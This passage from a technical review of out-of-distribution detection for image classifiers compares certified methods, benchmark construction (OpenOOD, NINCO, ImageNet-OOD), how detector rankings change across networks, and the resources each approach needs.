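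A detector with these figures is not yet usable as an alarm. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the ProoD network for CIFAR-10 accepted 9% of unaltered house-number images and all of those altered by an attack. Meinke and colleagues found no method that had a useful guarantee at that threshold and kept its ordinary performance.

GOOD and ProoD guarantee nothing about familiar images that someone has altered, which a detector might wrongly flag or the classifier might mislabel. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, cover both familiar and unfamiliar images with a technique that works for any architecture and needs no further training. Such smoothing methods add random noise to many copies of an image, remove it with a diffusion model and combine the classifier's outputs,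 so the result changes only slowly as the image changes. The guarantee holds for changes up to a certain overall size, whereas GOOD and ProoD limit the change to each pixel, so their bounds are not directly comparable. Franco and colleagues report an improvement over earlier approaches of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100, but these figures are averages over all their detection measures and don't show how much of the gain is in the guarantees.

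## Which approach does better in tests, and what do the tests measure?

Guarantees against attackers are still too weak to guide the choice of a detector, so researchers mostly compare average results on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a classifier's training set, new images from the same source, and several other collections that serve as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The best-performing method can depend on the choice of those collections and on which images a detector is supposed to flag.

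### How a benchmark is built

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang, Yang and colleagues train the CIFAR-10 classifier on the standard 50,000 images and use 9,000 others as familiar test images. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures of objects. The far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far-OOD sets are wildlife photographs, textures and OpenImage-O, a selection from OpenImages.

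Many detectors have adjustable settings, and tuning them on the test anomalies makes the results look too good. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. Outliers used for training must also exclude the test classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training outliers in the first version of OpenOOD included some of these classes, so methods trained on them could learn those classes directly.

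The out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets can also contain classes the classifier was trained on. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, pointed out that researchers were using Tiny ImageNet as OOD data for CIFAR-10, although both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the Places365 scene images.

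Such contamination penalises good detectors. Suppose a fifth of the images in an OOD set actually show known classes. A perfect detector would accept 95% of them, as it does other images of those classes, so its FPR@95 would be 19% instead of zero and its AUROC would be 0.90 instead of 1.

*In or Out?* introduced NINCO to avoid this problem. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO covers 64 classes, and its creators checked every image by hand for ImageNet objects. *In or Out?* found that, with images of known classes removed, many detectors worked better than earlier figures had suggested, but many combinations of detector and classifier failed even basic checks.

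### Separating new classes from new sources

A clean OOD set can still mislead if its images come from a different source than the training images, because a detector may respond to how the images were collected instead of what they show. To reduce this effect, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) takes its test images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes and whose images were all gathered in the same way.

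They first removed the 1,000 known classes, along with any broader or narrower categories. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed all living things, because the category tree mixes biological groups with everyday ones. For instance, the tree does not place cattle under "herbivore", although the herbivore pictures include cattle.

Another step dealt with classifiers that learn broader distinctions than their labels suggest. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may learn only to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore replaced each known class with the broadest category that still distinguished it from the others. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, which excluded violas, for instance,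 because they look too much like violins. They spent six more hours checking for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

These rules make the labels more reliable but narrow the test. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it cannot measure how well a detector finds an unfamiliar insect or a new breed of dog.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the first two columns of figures, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the third, they are sketches of ImageNet classes, and the OOD images are from ImageNet-OOD. The last column instead measures how well each method detects wrong answers on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together. ASH sets small features to zero and adjusts the rest before recomputing the logits.

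| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

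On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the top probability by 0.055, but on ImageNet-OOD it falls slightly behind, and none of the eight alternatives beats the top probability by as much as 0.01. Every score in the third column is below 0.5, so the detector usually scores a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had similarly found that every approach did much worse in their "full-spectrum" tests, which add covariate-shifted images to the familiar set.

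Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that recent detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Because OpenImage-O might contain more distant classes, they also compared images at similar distances from the training data. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected artistic renditions of known classes better than photographs of new classes. This supports their conclusion if the separate network measures both kinds of shift fairly.

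A photograph of an ostrich also illustrates the effect. All the scores shown ranked the original photograph above at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. In a zoomed-in version, the classifier was still 98% confident that it saw an ostrich, and its top probability still ranked the photograph above 95% of those images. But the energy score ranked it above only 84% of them, and ViM above 62%.

They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. They argue that no image should be familiar to such a network, so the AUROC should be 0.5. It was close to 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy images as more familiar. The argument is weaker for Mahalanobis distance, which still uses the means and covariance of the training images. Even so, the test shows that a detector can pick up blur without any information about the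 classes.

### New classes or wrong answers?

The last column of the table reflects a disagreement about what a detector is for. Suppose a classifier was trained on two breeds of dog and mistakes one for the other. A detector meant to find new classes should accept the picture because the classifier was trained on that breed, while a detector meant to catch the classifier's errors should flag it.

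Ahmed and Courville want detectors to find new classes but ignore a change of camera. An app for naturalists should refer an undiscovered species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should flag a disease it was not trained on. They add that what counts as new depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still find the bed.

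They therefore recommend training a classifier on all but one class of a dataset, using the missing class as the anomaly, and repeating this for every class. Familiar and unfamiliar images then come from the same source. For harder tests, they propose small groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider. However, each test needs a newly trained classifier. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves ImageNet's training set intact so that researchers can test existing networks.

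Ahmed and Courville also prefer average precision to AUROC because real anomalies are rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and average precision combines its values over all thresholds. The detector in the earlier example caught eight of ten anomalies but also flagged about 50 ordinary inputs, so its precision was about 14%.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors should discard wrong predictions, whatever the cause. They argue that the boundary of the training distribution is unclear. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the images become OOD, but the labels make it possible to check which predictions are wrong.

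They then measured what share of errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, simulating the detector from the known source of each image. They used three training sets, two networks and nine OOD sets per training set, covering new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. When the OOD images showed new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector accepted every mistake on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered or attacked, it caught a smaller share and also discarded many correct predictions.

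The share of errors a detector catches depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose a classifier makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images. If 10,000 images of new classes arrive as well, the perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 arrive, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%. In a system that rarely meets new classes, mistakes on familiar images could make up a far larger share of errors than they did in the experiment.

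The best score depends on whether the detector is meant to find new classes or errors. Let r again be the probability that an input is in-distribution, and m the probability of the top class if it is. The best score for finding new classes is r. For finding errors, it is r · m, because a prediction is correct only if the input belongs to a known class and the classifier has picked the right one. A detector that can hardly estimate r can still rank inputs by m, which the top probability measures on familiar images.

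This fits the results of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. Of the nine scores they tested, the top probability was the best at detecting errors in all five comparisons. The maximum logit beat it by 0.007 at finding the new classes in ImageNet-OOD but trailed by 0.028 at finding errors. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit gave higher scores to familiar images that the network had misclassified. This makes those images easier to separate from new classes but harder to detect as errors.

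Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that the ranking changes with what the detectors are meant to detect, but their comparison does not establish that confidence performs best. They found that ReAct's benefits were clearest when the aim was to detect errors, whereas in the ImageNet tests ReAct was far worse at this than the top probability. ReAct clips large features, which may suit some networks better than others.

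*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, also separates OOD detection from finding a model's errors, and calls the first at best a rough proxy for the second. That seems right for a landing system, where a wrong answer is dangerous whatever caused it. A survey looking for undiscovered species needs to find inputs unlike the training data, but confidence scores would flag many blurred pictures of common insects.

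### Rankings across networks and training methods

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four sets of small images. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch in three ways and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They used CLIP features to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups. They tested the detection of OOD images separately from the detection of ordinary mistakes, and compared OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

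Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes for both kinds of network. For OOD images, the leading scores depended on the network and the distance:

| OOD group | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Middle | Energy, comparisons with class means and class boundaries | Error in reconstructing the features |
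| Far | Comparisons with class means, class boundaries and nearest neighbours | Features outside the usual directions, including ViM |

Unlike VGG-13, the transformer was pretrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study that does isolate the effect of training. In it, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and no detector was best for every recipe.

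Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a new network. They based the prediction on how tightly the network's training features cluster by class and how well the class means line up with the classifier's weights. They learned the relationship from VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks without using any OOD images for the latter. For each network, the method proposed about eight of the 22 scores. They then measured how far the best score on that list fell short of the best of all 22. On average, this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than the shortfall from always using the best single score.

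This comparison favours the predicted list, because it counts only the best of about eight scores, and a user would still have to choose among them. Random lists of the same length are a fairer baseline. The predicted lists had a shortfall about 36% smaller than that of random lists for near and middle OOD, and 65% smaller for far OOD. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, random lists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method seems useful only for closely related convolutional networks.

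In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk compared 17 scores on five networks, using the same stored features for every score. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets for some of these scores. Scaled Mahalanobis is the MDS++ score described earlier, and ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
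|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Scaled Mahalanobis | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 |
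| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

ASH did best on OpenImage-O in the earlier test of convolutional networks, but it did worse than guessing on ViT and little better on Swin, the other transformer. Yang, Kim and Bahk explain that ASH relies on most features being near zero, as in networks with ReLU units, whereas transformer features are spread more evenly. ComboOOD did best on both CIFAR-100 networks but worse than the energy score on all three ImageNet networks.

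Part of this instability comes from the test's design. On ImageNet, the scores that need training features were computed using only about 1% of the training images. Using all of them raised ComboOOD's AUROC on ViT from 0.712 to 0.837 and improved nearest neighbours even more. Much of CORE's lead over these two scores on ViT therefore came from the shortage of training images. CORE's lead over scaled Mahalanobis on ViT was at most 0.003, whether 1% or all of the images were used.

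Which method does better depends as much on the OOD set as on the network. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, energy beat scaled Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, 0.792 to 0.716, but lost on house numbers, 0.835 to 0.897. On Swin, the two were almost equal on SSB-Hard, but scaled Mahalanobis led on ImageNet-O, 0.933 to 0.828. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes ImageNet-O as a set of images that networks tend to misclassify with high confidence, which puts confidence scores at a disadvantage. The set is also contaminated, because it includes pastry dough and "dough" is an ImageNet class.

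Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had already found such reversals with three older methods on 16 pairs of training and OOD sets. With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With a tenth of the data, it beat ODIN on only three, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples. The results were not random, though, since ODIN and Mahalanobis distance each beat the top probability on 14 pairs with all the data.

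They also built two small examples, and each kind of score fails in one of them. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. Distance has an AUROC of 1, but the top probability has an AUROC of 0 because a linear classifier grows more confident away from its boundary. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, with a few stray training points nearby. The top probability has an AUROC of 1 and distance has an AUROC of 0.325. Averaging results over more datasets cannot show which case a particular user will face.

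### Proxy signals and densities on equal terms

A fair comparison should use the same training images and the same encoder for both approaches. The tests in *CORE* do this for simple densities over features, because they include scaled Mahalanobis distance, which corresponds to a normal density for each class. Scaled Mahalanobis distance did better than energy on all five networks, but without scaling it did worse on three of them.

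In the ImageNet-OOD tests, unscaled Mahalanobis distance also scored well below energy, at 0.648 compared with 0.799. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky did not test a scaled version, so their result does not show that feature densities in general are worse at finding new classes. More flexible densities make little difference. On the same vision transformer, Ding and colleagues' diffusion density came close to ViM.

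None of these benchmarks includes a density model over pixels. The closest to a matched comparison is a test of JEM, in which the model's confidence detected out-of-distribution images better than its own pixel density did, but this result covers only one model, from 2019.

Comparing AUROCs from separate papers is not a fair test, because classifiers learn from labels that pixel models never receive, and many classifiers start from networks pretrained on far larger collections. A fair test would use the same training images, outside data and amount of computation for both, and would include both simple and detailed OOD images. The failures of pixel models on house numbers show that their raw likelihoods are unsafe, but without such a test we don't know how well the best corrected pixel models compare with current classifier scores.

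### What each approach needs

No approach is best overall, so the choice may depend on practical requirements. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) sort detectors by whether they need extra work during training, in a calibration step afterwards, or only when an input arrives. This distinction matters most for a classifier that keeps learning new classes, because its features drift and the stored mean for each class goes out of date. The researchers combined 14 detectors with 15 ways of training a network on CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time. The top probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy were the most reliable, while Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost every setting.

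The methods also need different amounts of storage. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CORE stores one direction per class, about 8 MB in total, while a nearest-neighbour search needs an index of all the training features, which takes about 10 GB.

The table lists what each approach needs beyond a trained classifier or encoder. The computation listed excludes the classifier's usual pass over the image.

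| Approach | Labels for the detector | Extra training | Outlier data | Access to features | Extra computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, maximum logit, energy | None | None | None | No | Almost none |
| ODIN | None | None, but two settings to tune | Sometimes, for tuning | No, but needs gradients | A gradient and a second pass |
| Ensembles | Class labels | Several more classifiers | None | No | One pass per extra network |
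| Mahalanobis distance | Class labels | None, but fits means and a covariance | None | Yes | A distance to each class mean |
| Nearest neighbours | None | None, but stores training features | None | Yes | A search through the stored features |
| CORE | Class labels | None, but averages residuals for each class | None | Yes, and last-layer weights | Two dot products and a few simple operations |
| Flow or diffusion density over features | Usually none | A density model | None | Yes | One pass for a flow, many for a diffusion model |
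| Density over pixels | None | A full model of the images | None for plain likelihood | No | One or more passes through a second network |
| Likelihood ratio over pixels | None | Usually two models | Depends on the stand-in | No | Both models, or one and a file compressor |
| Training on outliers | Class labels | Retraining or fine-tuning the classifier | Yes | No | Almost none |
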